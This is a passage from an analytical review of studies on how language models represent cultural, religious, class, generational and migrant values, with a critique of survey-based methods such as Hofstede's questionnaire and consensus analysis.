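*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) used surveys about religion that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, conducted in 12 Asian countries and territories. It compared the probability a model gave to each answer option with the share of people who had chosen it, and didn't ask the models to write anything. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched public opinion fairly closely on broad social issues but did badly on religious views, especially those of minorities. Describing the respondent's group or asking in a local language reduced the errors but didn't remove them.

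Models can also treat religions unequally when the prompt names no country. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) tested 20 models on questions about conversion between 14 religious categories. Every model treated some conversions differently from the same conversion in reverse. The pair of religions accounted for 30.2% of the variation in the results, the model for 14.8%, and the combination of the two for another 21.1%, so the models don't all favour the same faiths. The study didn't compare the replies with believers' own values, so it is evidence about fairness and not about cultural alignment.

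Models can also fail religious users by leaving religion out. For *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), 1,125 people rated how relevant religious ideas, practices or leaders were to everyday ethical questions. The models seldom mentioned religion in their answers, even where people thought it relevant. A devout user who doesn't mention her faith will probably get secular advice, and adding her country to the prompt may not change that, since most countries have both devout and secular people.

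### Migrants and people of mixed heritage

For a migrant, either the country of birth or the country of residence could serve as the proxy for culture. The standard prompt avoids this choice, because Tao and colleagues told the model that it was born in Thailand *and* living in Thailand. Surveys of residents use the country of residence, so a Turkish migrant in Berlin counts towards the German average.

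Whether migrants' values lie between those of the two countries is something a survey can measure. If o is the share of people who agree with a statement in the country of origin, h the share in the host country and m the share among migrants, then their position is

k = (m − o) / (h − o).

A k of 0 means migrants answer like people in the country they left, and a k of 1 means they answer like people in the country they moved to. The value can also fall below 0 or above 1, for example if migrants hold on to a custom that is fading at home.

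*A Threat to the Occident?* provides half the data needed for the formula, comparing Muslim immigrants in four Western European countries with Christian and non-religious natives. In all four, the immigrants scored highest on conservation values (tradition, conformity and security), followed by Christians and then non-religious natives. The immigrants' high scores stood out most in Sweden and less in France and Belgium. Without figures from the countries of origin, k remains unknown. The results also complicate h, because migrants appear closer to the host country when compared with its Christians than with its non-religious natives.

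Two other studies suggest that people's country of origin still influences them after they move. *Childhood predictors of adults' belief in god, gods, and spiritual forces*, which covers 22 countries, found that people who had been immigrants as children were more likely to believe in God in Spain, Germany, Australia and Sweden, and less likely in Israel. It suggests that many immigrants to the first four countries had come from more religious ones, while Israel's largest immigrant group, from Russia, is less religious than the average Israeli. In the study of safety ratings, sorting people into cultural zones by country of birth fit the data better than sorting them by country of residence. The two groupings differ only for people who have moved from one zone to another, so the better fit must come from them. Neither study gives a k, but both are evidence against treating migrants as typical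 residents of the host country.

Few tests of language models involve migrant or mixed-heritage users. Two prompts from the study of China's border peoples come closest. One asks about the ethnicity of someone whose parents are Dai from Xishuangbanna but who grew up in Chiang Mai, Thailand. The other asks whether a person can be both Dai and Thai. Across all nine communities, questions of these two kinds produced 72 answers, and 19 of them (26%) reduced identity to official registration. These questions are only about such people, and nobody tested how models respond when those people ask for advice.

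*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) used ordinary requests for advice that named no nationality, and found that the language of the request changed the cultural context of the answer. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) separately varied the language of a question and the culture it was about, and found that models answered questions about a culture better in that culture's own language than in English. A Londoner who asks in English about her Punjabi grandmother's funeral may therefore get British assumptions and worse information about Punjabi customs. This is a guess, because neither study tested such a user.

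A proper test would need four samples for each migration route: people in the country of origin, migrants, migrants' children, and natives of the host country. With 400 people in each, the margin of error would be about 5 points. The researchers would have to record faith, region of origin and age at arrival. They would also need to find out how migrants differed from their compatriots before they left, perhaps by interviewing siblings who stayed behind. Otherwise a k of 0.5 could mean either that migrants had changed or that the people who moved already resembled the host population.

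The questions should cover several parts of life, because a single k can mislead. In an invented example, 80% of people in the country of origin, 40% in the host country and 75% of migrants say that children should house their ageing parents. The shares who say that a married woman should have a career are 30% in the country of origin, 70% in the host country and 65% among migrants. k is 0.125 for the first question and 0.875 for the second, which average 0.5. A model that placed migrants halfway between the two countries on every question would be wrong by 15 percentage points on both.

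*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) offers a method for collecting such data, though it isn't specific to migrants. It samples members of a cultural community, gives them realistic scenarios on which cultures are likely to differ, and records both their responses and their reasons. The reasons would be especially useful for people of mixed heritage. Two sisters with a Turkish father and a German mother might both send money to their grandparents, one because she sees it as a duty and the other because their pension is small. If the pension went up, only the first would want a model to assume that she'd keep sending money.

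## What changes when class, generation and disagreement inside a country are counted

Class and age divide people in every country, even one where almost everyone shares a language and a religion. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) is an early test of how well models reflect these divisions. AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues chose Egyptian and American respondents to the World Values Survey and described each one to a model by region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They matched each Egyptian with an American whose description differed only in region, which gave 303 descriptions per country.

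Four models, all long out of date, answered 30 survey questions in the role of each person, and the researchers compared their answers with the real person's. They gave partial credit for near misses and left out any question on which the two counterparts had agreed. The models averaged 59.1 out of 100 for the Americans and 47.2 for the Egyptians. The two samples had the same mix of classes and education levels, so the mix can't explain the gap.

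Averaged over both countries, the models were more accurate for men, older people, people with more education and people of higher class. AlKhamissi and colleagues had expected the class result because models learn from online text, and a working-class resident of Aswan, in southern Egypt, probably contributes less of it than an upper-middle-class resident of Cairo. Telling GPT-3.5 to reason like an anthropologist about each person raised its score for the Egyptians from 48.3 to 51.0 and made the scores more even across classes.

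But the researchers didn't measure how much each class writes online, and the lower accuracy could have another cause. If poorer people disagree more among themselves, any single guess about them will be wrong more often. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, examined the life satisfaction of 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. Answers varied 23% more among people with less schooling than among those with tertiary education, and generally varied more among people with low incomes. If the same is true of values, part of the class gap would appear even in a model that had learned equally from everyone.

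### Class in 30 countries

Later work covers more countries and newer models. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put value questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, without asking them to play anyone. They asked each question 20 times, took the model's most common answer, and compared it with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. A person's score on a question was

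1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options,

which they averaged over the questions. People with more education, more money and white-collar jobs scored higher, meaning that their views were closer to the models'. The differences are modest, as they show when converted into steps on a question with five options:

| Higher-scoring and lower-scoring group | Difference in score | Steps on a five-option question |
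|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| People who find it easiest and hardest to live on their income | 0.039 | 0.19 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 | 0.45 |

People who spent the most time online scored high, but so did those who spent the least, which doesn't fit the idea that models simply match the people who write online. Wightman and colleagues suggest that traditional views explain some of the differences. Several questions were about gay rights and gender equality, which most models either support or decline to discuss.

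In this study, no social trait divided people as much as country did, although Taras and colleagues found that occupation separates people better than country on attitudes to power. Country alone accounted for 7% to 28% of the variation in people's scores, depending on the model. That was at least as much as 15 social traits combined, including education, income, occupation, religion and generation. Country and traits together accounted for 28% to 43%. Reweighting the samples so that every country had a similar mix of traits hardly reduced the differences between countries.

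This is good evidence that class can't replace country in Europe, and that using both is better than using either alone. The percentages aren't comparable with Hofstede's 4.2%, because each person's score is already an average over many questions and measures closeness to one model. They also depend on the subject. For most of the models, country accounted for much less of the variation on 21 questions about personal values, such as how much someone cares about tradition or success.

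Wightman and colleagues also compared a simple formula that adds up the effects of each trait with software that can detect when particular combinations of traits have an extra effect. The software predicted scores only slightly better for nearly all the language models. A poor, elderly Muslim's distance from a model can therefore be roughly predicted by adding up the effects of income, age and religion. This weakens the case for studying every combination of groups separately, at least for this measure.

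### Which generation do models resemble?

The evidence on age is less consistent. *The Generation Gap* (Liu, Maturi and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of six older models with those of six age groups, from 18–24 to 65 and over, in World Values Survey data from 62 countries. For each of 13 subjects, the researchers ranked the age groups by how close their average answers were to the model's. Younger groups tended to rank closer in the United States and China, but the pattern was weaker in Ethiopia and Nigeria. Ranks don't show how large the differences are, since distances of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 produce the same ranking as distances of 1, 2 and 3. When the researchers told ChatGPT to answer as an American of a given age, its answers moved no closer to that age group's on 8 of the 13 subjects.

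| Study | How the models answered | Ages they matched best |
|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | As Egyptians and Americans with a given background | Older |
| Liu and colleagues | For themselves, compared with Americans | Younger |
| Tan and colleagues | As members of Singaporean subgroups | Younger |
| Wightman and colleagues | For themselves, compared with Europeans | Middle generations on average |

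These studies used different models, questions and countries, so their results can all be correct. The European average also combines models with quite different patterns, and Wightman and colleagues conclude that the fit with young or old people depends mainly on the model. There is no sound basis for saying that language models in general have young people's values.

A model told someone's age can even get the difference between age groups backwards. Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, asked three models to answer as younger or older adults in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. They used three questions about loneliness, which together give a score from 3 to 9. In the human survey, younger adults were lonelier in all four countries. The French results were:

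| France | Aged 18–34 | Aged 65 and over | Older minus younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human survey | 5.05 | 4.06 | −1.00 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 5.09 | 6.02 | +0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.43 | 5.19 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.34 | 3.40 | −0.93 |

Mistral's estimate of loneliness was almost exactly right for young French adults but far too high for older ones, in line with a common stereotype of old age. Mistral also reversed the difference between the age groups in Italy and Poland, as did Terra. DeepSeek came close to the true difference in France only because it underestimated loneliness in both groups by about 0.7 points, an error that researchers would have missed if they had checked only the difference.

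When Li and colleagues asked Mistral and Terra to estimate the spread of scores in an age group instead of playing one member of it, both models came closer to the true difference in every country. Loneliness is an experience, not a value, so these results are mainly evidence about how models respond to an age label.

### Age or year of birth?

An age group with distinctive answers may not be a generation with its own culture. Tan and colleagues found that when Singaporeans rated how essential taxing the rich to help the poor is to democracy, those aged 65 and over most often chose 10 out of 10, while those aged 25 to 34 most often chose 5. People of working age pay more tax, so today's young adults may come to agree with the older group after retiring. Alternatively, people born in different decades may have had such different chances to build wealth that they will never agree. Tan and colleagues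 mention both influences.

A single survey can't separate them, because

age = year of the survey − year of birth,

so everyone who differs in age also differs in year of birth. Repeating the survey helps less than one might expect. Suppose these shares of people say that religion is very important to them:

| Age | Survey in 2005 | Survey in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40% | 20% |
| 50 | 60% | 40% |

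People born in 1975 were 30 in 2005 and 50 in 2025, and the figure for them is 40% both times. This could be because people keep the views they grew up with, and each generation is less religious than the one before. It could also be because everyone became 20 points more religious between the ages of 30 and 50, while the whole country became 20 points less religious over the same two decades. Only the first explanation makes the generation a lasting unit of culture. As long as all the trends are steady, more surveys won't show which explanation is right, so researchers need other evidence, such as an event that affected one generation but not the ones before and after it.

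Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with three successive rounds of the World Values Survey on 75 questions that appeared in all three. The models were closest to the latest round. The comparison covered only countries whose opinions the models already matched well. It also can't separate the effect of survey date from that of generation, because later rounds include more people born recently.

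Labels can also confuse age with year of birth. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained on posts from online forums, including one for "old people". Following that forum's own definition, they matched the forum with survey respondents born in or before 1980, some of whom were still in their thirties when the survey began in 2017.

### Looking for shared culture in the answers

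All these studies decide in advance who belongs together. *Cultural consensus theory*, which anthropologists developed in the 1980s, starts from the answers and tests whether one pattern runs through them. It is the method that Pothugunta and Lalor used to compare ethnically uniform and diverse countries. In an invented example, five people rate how important four things are to them, from 1 to 5:

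| Person | Politics | Career | Obeying elders | Family | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Plain average | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 4.4 | |
| Weighted average | 1.3 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 4.3 | |

The researcher first correlates each person's answers with everyone else's. The answers of A, B and C correlate perfectly because they rise and fall together, even though B avoids the ends of the scale. The answers of D and E also correlate perfectly with each other, but their correlation with those of A, B and C is 0.

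Factor analysis then finds the pattern, called the *first factor*, that accounts for as much of this agreement as possible. Each factor has an *eigenvalue*, which measures how much agreement it accounts for. With five people the eigenvalues add up to 5, and here they are 3, 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the first factor's share is 3/5, or 60%. By a common rule of thumb, a group has one shared culture only if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second. Here it is only 1.5 times as large, so the method correctly shows that these five people don't share one pattern.

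A person's *competence* is how closely their answers follow the first factor. The term is unfortunate because D and E belong to a minority with different priorities and aren't ignorant. Weighting the answers by competence removes D and E from the result, so the weighted average for obeying elders is 1.3, although two of the five people rated it 4 or 5.

Pothugunta and Lalor's calculation of competence could hide a deep division within a country because it ignores whether a person follows the pattern or its opposite. Suppose half a country answers four questions 1, 5, 1, 5 and the other half answers 5, 1, 5, 1. The first factor then accounts for all the variation and everybody gets a competence of 1, so two opposed camps would look like one culture in perfect agreement. In the original method, half the people would have negative scores, which would show the split.

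### Too much agreement, or none

The study covered 12 subjects. Ten models answered each question under six wordings of the prompt, which produced 60 sets of answers per country. For each subject, Pothugunta and Lalor calculated how often the models' weighted average, rounded to the nearest option, matched people's. They also subtracted the first factor's share among people from its share among models. A positive difference means the models agreed with one another more than people did.

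| Subject | Same answer, diverse countries | Extra agreement, diverse countries | Same answer, uniform countries | Extra agreement, uniform countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80% | +0.23 | 88% | +0.12 |
| Religious values | 100% | +0.17 | 80% | +0.18 |
| Science and technology | 36% | +0.20 | 48% | +0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | −0.03 | 36% | −0.31 |

On corruption and religion, the models usually gave the same answer as people but overstated how widely people share it. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another, but mostly on answers that differed from people's. On well-being in the uniform countries, the models did not share the consensus found among people. However, the well-being questions are about how often a family has gone without things such as food or medicine, so they measure living standards more than culture. The models agreed with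 one another more than people did on ten of the 12 subjects in the diverse countries and on eight in the uniform ones.

The wording of the prompts probably causes some of this extra agreement. Most prompts asked how "someone from" the country would answer, so each reply is an estimate of a typical person's answer. Ten models can give the same answer for a typical Peruvian even if Peruvians disagree with one another.

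To sort the countries, Pothugunta and Lalor used the *ethnic fractionalization index*, the probability that two people chosen at random from a country belong to different ethnic groups. It equals one minus the sum of the squared group shares. For groups of 50%, 30% and 20%, it is

1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

Japan (0.01), Armenia, the Netherlands, Greece and Germany (0.17) counted as "single-culture". The United States (0.49), Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru (0.66) counted as "multi-culture". The index does not fully support these labels, because it measures the number and size of ethnic groups, not whether their values differ. A country with one ethnic group scores 0 even if its social classes or generations disagree strongly. The figures also date from around 2000.

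Five countries of each kind are too few for a firm comparison. On migration, the models gave the same answer as people 25% of the time in the diverse countries and 65% in the uniform ones. Even this gap wasn't statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing 12 subjects. The lack of a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that models represent diverse countries as well as uniform ones.

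The study also starts from the country. The prompts name a country, and the researchers look for consensus only among people within the same country. They could instead pool respondents from all ten countries and see whether patterns in the answers follow national borders, social classes or something else.

### Restoring the spread of opinion

Models also produce too little disagreement when they receive a detailed description of each person. Powdthavee gave six models a profile of every survey respondent, including work, religion, income and trust, and asked them to predict the person's life satisfaction from 1 to 10. Among people at the same income level, the standard deviation averaged 2.17 in the survey. In the models' predictions, it ranged from 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is 60% and 24% lower than in the survey.

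All six models still predicted more varied answers among poorer, less educated and unemployed people, as in the survey. To check this, Powdthavee divided each group's standard deviation by the average for the same model. If two groups have standard deviations of 3 and 2 in the survey and 1.5 and 1 in a model's predictions, the model has halved the spread but kept the ratio between the groups. For Claude Sonnet 5, the relative decline in spread from poorer to richer people was almost the same as in the survey, and it barely changed when Powdthavee removed income from the profiles. The model could apparently infer the pattern from related facts, such as education and hardship.

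Some of the missing spread is also what good guessing looks like. If the facts in a profile account for 25% of the variance in people's answers, even perfect use of those facts gives predictions with a standard deviation of

√0.25 = 0.5

times the real one, because people with identical profiles get the same prediction but give different answers. Conventional statistical predictions, which Powdthavee had fitted to the survey's own answers, also varied too little. The shortfall becomes a fault when someone treats the predictions as a substitute for the population.

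For half of the survey questions in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025), a model generated claims that all expressed the same view, whatever the respondent's demographics.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, published in May 2026, proposes a way to put the spread back. In ten countries and territories, the answers of 12 models varied much less than people's. Describing simulated people by their individual values instead of their country helped, but a large gap remained. The researchers therefore adjusted the probability that the model gave to each answer. If p is the original probability of an answer with the number r, the new one is proportional to

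p<sup>1/T</sup> × e<sup>βr</sup>.

A T above 1 flattens the distribution, making unlikely answers more common. Flattening also tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale, so the researchers choose β to move it back. In an invented example with four possible answers, T is 2 and β is about −0.18:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's original probabilities | 9% | 81% | 9% | 1% | 2.02 | 0.47 |
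| After flattening | 19% | 56% | 19% | 6% | 2.13 | 0.78 |
| After moving the average back | 23% | 57% | 16% | 4% | 2.02 | 0.75 |

For each question, the researchers set T using people's answers to all the other questions. The adjusted distributions were much closer to the human ones and had the same averages as before.

This makes a simulated population look more realistic, but it doesn't show who holds which view. In the invented country from the first section, swapping the north's answers with the south's would change neither the average nor the spread. The researchers warn that better predictions for a population don't mean accurate predictions for individuals.

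Checking which opinions go together is a more demanding test. Williams and colleagues compared two ways of making a small model represent ten groups, such as women, Germans and conservatives, on 193 survey questions. They either named the group in the prompt or used a version of the model trained on posts from that group's online forum. Training matched people's answers to individual questions more closely. Naming the group was slightly better at reproducing the correlations between questions, but neither method did this well. The researchers calculated the correlations from the groups' average answers, so even a perfect match would show only that groups with one opinion tend to have another, not that the same people hold both.

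## Do value surveys record culture?

Some researchers compare models with social classes or generations instead of countries, but most of them still use questions from value surveys. The choice of group is separate from the choice of questions. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) tells models to imagine being "a Chinese female teacher", a much narrower description than "Chinese", and then gives them survey questions.

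Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, did something similar with JEV, a model released in September 2026 that gives a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. They described Saudi and American respondents by age and gender as well as nationality. Age shifted JEV's answers about as much as nationality did. But all 24 questions came from the 2013 version of Hofstede's questionnaire, which is mostly about work, private life and attitudes to authority. Someone who thinks culture lies in cooking, greetings or mourning would object to both studies, however finely they divided people.

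### What fits on a scale

Respondents to the World Values Survey rate, on scales from 1 to 10, how important God is in their lives and how justifiable abortion is. Hofstede's 2013 questionnaire includes "Are you a happy person?" and a question about how often "subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss".

Questions like these work well for opinions that people hold and can state. With a good sample, the answers show how divided a country is, whether the division has grown, and which opinions go together. Schwartz (2023), in *Suggestions for the ESS core module from Shalom Schwartz*, argued that the European Social Survey should include values because they help explain attitudes and actions and can reveal social change.

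A number leaves out people's reasons. Two people may both rate abortion 2 on a survey scale, one because his church forbids it and the other because of something she saw as a nurse. The scale also leaves out things people do or know without having an opinion about them, such as how to refuse a second helping politely, or what a kola nut that breaks into five parts means to an Igbo family. Geertz's thick description is meant to capture such details.

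Some of these gaps arise because value surveys focus on values, not because they are questionnaires. Madhusudan and colleagues used a questionnaire to record gifts and festivals in India, and Eriksson and colleagues had people rate everyday behaviour. Even value surveys cover a few practices, such as signing petitions and attending religious services.

Most studies also compare only one question at a time, ignoring how people's answers to different questions are linked, even though the survey files contain the data needed to check this. People who want a larger role for religion, for example, may be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave four small models 143 questions from the World Values Survey and checked whether their answers were linked in the same way as people's.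 In one set-up, Mistral's average answers were about as close to Americans' as the averages of other Western countries are. But its pattern of links between answers was 1.62 away from the American one, while the populations of different countries were 0.64 to 0.95 apart. The models answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, which may have made their answers too consistent.

### Testing Hofstede's questionnaire on people

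Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, tested whether the 2013 questionnaire measures the dimensions it is supposed to. They put 12 of its questions to 22,863 people in 57 countries, 79% of them students. These questions are meant to measure three of the six dimensions: individualism, power distance and indulgence (how freely a society lets people enjoy life).

Each dimension combines four questions. If all four measure the same thing, countries that score high on one should tend to score high on the others. The usual measure of this is *Cronbach's alpha*. For four questions with an average correlation of r between them, it is

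alpha = 4r / (1 + 3r).

Researchers generally want an alpha of at least 0.70, which requires an r of about 0.37. The third column below is calculated from the alphas using this formula.

| Dimension | Alpha | Average correlation between its questions | Correlation with Hofstede's published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

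The negative figure for power distance means that countries with high scores on some of its questions tended to have low scores on others.

When other researchers found low alphas for an earlier version of the questionnaire, Hofstede answered that the country scores were known to be valid, so the questionnaire must be reliable. A scale can be useful even when its parts are unrelated, as when a count of recent misfortunes includes both illness and burglary. But the total should then correlate with other measures of the same thing, and Gerlach and Eriksson consider a correlation adequate only above 0.60.

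The samples probably don't explain the poor results. On another set of values, concerning personal autonomy, their country averages correlated at 0.65 with those from the World Values Survey's representative samples. Nor would it explain all of the poor results that students may know little about bosses. Eight of the 12 questions are about work, but none of the indulgence questions are, and that dimension also did badly.

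Cultural change since Hofstede's original survey around 1970 could explain the weak match with his scores, but not why answers to the questions are inconsistent with one another. Revisions to the questionnaire are a more likely cause. Only one of the four power distance questions, about whether an employee should have two bosses, resembles a question in the original survey. It also had the strongest correlation with the published scores, at 0.54.

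This is strong evidence against three scales of one questionnaire. It doesn't count against the World Values Survey, which supplied the successful comparison.

### Testing models with the same questionnaire

In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (December 2025), Luther and Brown put all 24 questions to eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Each model completed the questionnaire 50 times with no country named and 50 times for each of six countries. Luther and Brown then added up the differences between the model's six scores and a country's published scores. With no country named, DeepSeek-V3.1's total difference from the United States was only 52 points, or about 9 per dimension. When told to answer for France, all eight models scored closer to the United States than to France. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), Luther and Brown compared six models in English and Chinese,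 and again found that the answers leaned towards the United States overall.

Gerlach and Eriksson's test on people makes these distances hard to interpret. If a model reproduced their respondents' answers perfectly, its country scores on the three dimensions they tested would correlate with the published scores at only 0.17 to 0.28, and it would look badly misaligned. A model that had learned the published scores from the internet could match them more closely than real people's answers do.

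Calculating the scores adds another difficulty. The formula for power distance is

35 × (m07 − m02) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + C,

where m07 is the average answer to question 7, and so on, and C is a constant that the researcher chooses. As Asseri and Asseri point out, drawing on *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), nobody has published the constants behind the official country scores. In an invented example, a model scores 10 before the constant is added, and the published scores of countries A and B are 60 and 40. With C at 50, the model matches A exactly. With C at 30, it matches B. Luther and Brown chose constants that centred the scores on 50, so their choice partly determines which country a model seems to resemble.

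Hofstede had warned against such comparisons in a 2013 note, writing that studies of new populations "cannot be expected to replicate the country scores", although they usually replicate the differences between countries. Asseri and Asseri therefore subtracted JEV's American scores from its Saudi ones, which removes the constant. In English, JEV's answers moved 87% of the way along Hofstede's Saudi–American difference. But JEV's Saudi score for long-term orientation was 33 points below its American score, whereas Hofstede's Saudi score is 10 points above the American one.

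Subtracting one country's score from another's removes the constants, but the questions may still not measure what they are meant to. Adding the same amount to every country's score doesn't change a correlation, so Gerlach and Eriksson had tested the differences that Hofstede expected to hold. JEV may be wrong about Saudis, or the questionnaire may not measure long-term orientation. To find out, researchers would need to ask matched groups of Saudis and Americans the same questions.

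Better questions won't help if the benchmark stays the same. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) replaced the questionnaire with statements from real debates, but still scored models on Hofstede's dimensions and compared the results with his country scores.

### Letting models answer freely

Some researchers blame the multiple-choice format. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) asked five models to answer as a 52-year-old married man from Berlin, Dhaka or New York. They used ten World Values Survey questions and Hofstede's 24, each in four formats: the original options, the options in reverse order, a statement that required a clear stance, and a statement the model could respond to freely. GPT-4o then converted each free answer into one of the survey's options. The researchers checked 200 answers and found that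 GPT-4o had chosen the right option in 95.7% of them.

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models show stronger cultural alignment when they can answer freely. In English, the original format gave the most exact matches with the World Values Survey in only a third of cases. But with four formats, each would come first in a quarter of cases by chance. The average scores with partial credit for near misses, over the five models, show a gain mainly for the United States:

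| Format (in English) | Germany | Bangladesh | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original options | 69.2 | 72.8 | 58.6 |
| Reversed options | 70.9 | 72.9 | 55.1 |
| Clear stance on a statement | 60.4 | 77.6 | 68.8 |
| Free response to a statement | 72.4 | 71.6 | 66.8 |

With only ten questions, one answer can move a model's score by as much as 10 points, so the smaller differences mean little. For all five models, three of the four Bengali scores repeat English scores from a different format, which looks like a copying error.

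For Germany and the United States, about 5% to 7% of the models' free answers fitted none of the survey's options, mostly on God and abortion. One reply called a person's relationship with God a private matter that nobody should impose on others. No such replies appeared for Bangladesh, or for the Philippines, which the researchers added as a check. The researchers suggest that the models were reflecting the individualism of German and American society. This is possible, but the models may also have learned to avoid taking sides on these subjects in Western contexts.

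The experiment is a better test of how to question a model than of what surveys miss. The remark about privacy gives a reason, which a scale leaves out, but the scoring had no category for it. The scoring converted the rest of the free answers back into survey options, so the survey was still the standard for judging them.

### Whether one subject can stand for another

A survey could still be a useful shortcut if a model that matched a country on a few values also matched it on everything else. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested a version of this idea with Hofstede's six dimensions and 65 countries. They grouped the countries using all six dimensions, then regrouped them using every smaller set of dimensions. They compared the results using the *adjusted Rand index*, which measures how consistently two groupings put the same pairs of countries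 together. It is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for an identical one.

The match was close to chance with one or two dimensions but rose above 0.8 with most of the dimensions. The pattern was similar for the published human scores and for the answers five models gave on behalf of the countries.

The low figures are good evidence that a narrow set of values can't represent a country's whole profile. They are also expected, since there would be little reason to name two dimensions separately if they sorted countries the same way. The high figures are less informative. Sorting countries by five dimensions uses five of the six dimensions in the full sorting, so a good match doesn't show that those five predict the sixth. The researchers also gave each model a different fifth of the countries, so the results mix differences between countries with differences between models.

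All six dimensions come from the same questionnaire, so nobody has yet tested the broader generalisation from values to manners or food. Eriksson and colleagues' results give little reason to expect it to hold. Even within their single study of everyday behaviour, the models ranked societies much more accurately on kissing than on talking.

Khan and colleagues also found that reordering the options, or asking for words instead of numbers, often changed models' answers by more than a typical difference between countries.

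### Asking people what matters in their culture

Another approach is to let people choose the subjects. For *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026), 5,629 people in 13 countries picked the three aspects of identity that matter most to their culture from a list of 19. Religion or tradition was the most common choice (48%), followed by family (39%), nationality (36%) and ethnicity or tribe (34%). At least 70% of Indonesians and Nigerians chose ethnicity or tribe, but only 12% of Italians did. This suggests that many people don't think of their culture mainly in national terms, although "tradition" could include national traditions.

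The survey also had an open question about which artifacts, practices or other attributes people considered most important in their culture. Van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Authenticity*, used the replies from nine of the countries to build an importance score for each of 11 subjects. A Japanese respondent, for example, listed shrines, temples, visits to graves and the Obon festival. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the subjects in every reply, and a subject's score was its share of all the labels for that country. Some of the results, in percent, were:

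| Subject | France | India | Japan | Mexico | Average of nine countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and physical spaces | 35.7 | 48.4 | 55.6 | 53.0 | 45.2 |
| Social practices and customs | 10.0 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 16.6 | 14.2 |
| Cuisine | 14.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 11.3 | 7.2 |
| Values, norms, beliefs and morality | 5.3 | 9.1 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Religious rituals | 4.1 | 9.9 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

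Only about one label in 15 was for values, which are all that the surveys above cover. That doesn't make values unimportant, because an open question can also miss parts of culture. The question's wording included artifacts and practices but not values, and people tend to leave out what they take for granted, as Zhou and colleagues argued about cultural facts on the web.

The figure for architecture is suspiciously high. The researchers checked 258 labelled replies and found 97% of the labels accurate, but this check can't show how many other subjects the labelling model missed. Architecture was also the first category on the model's list, and the order of options often affects which ones models choose.

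The researchers then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku about each country's culture, using 85 prompts five times each. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label the subjects mentioned in every answer, including its own. GPT-4o and Claude matched people's priorities less well the more a country differed culturally from the United States, while Gemini showed no such trend. All three models tended to cover everything instead of concentrating on the subjects people had named.

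Van Liemt and colleagues also report that the three models' errors correlated at about 0.97, and conclude that the models share a bias from their training. Much of this correlation follows from the way they calculated the errors. Each error is the model's figure minus the human figure, and the human figure is the same for all three models. Suppose every model gave each subject about 9%, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average human scores have a variance of about 145 across the 11 subjects, so the models' errors would correlate at

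145 / (145 + 2²) = 0.97

even though the models had no particular bias in common beyond covering everything evenly.

The comparison between people and models is also uneven, because people said what mattered to them, while the models received typical user requests, such as for travel information. A good answer to a travel request should mention food even if few residents named it as important to them.

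The study therefore makes progress on what to ask, but it still uses the country as its unit of analysis, which the researchers call a simplification. For example, one Mexican respondent wrote that each region has its own main dishes, but the researchers counted this reply towards a single national score for cuisine.

### When survey answers are the right evidence

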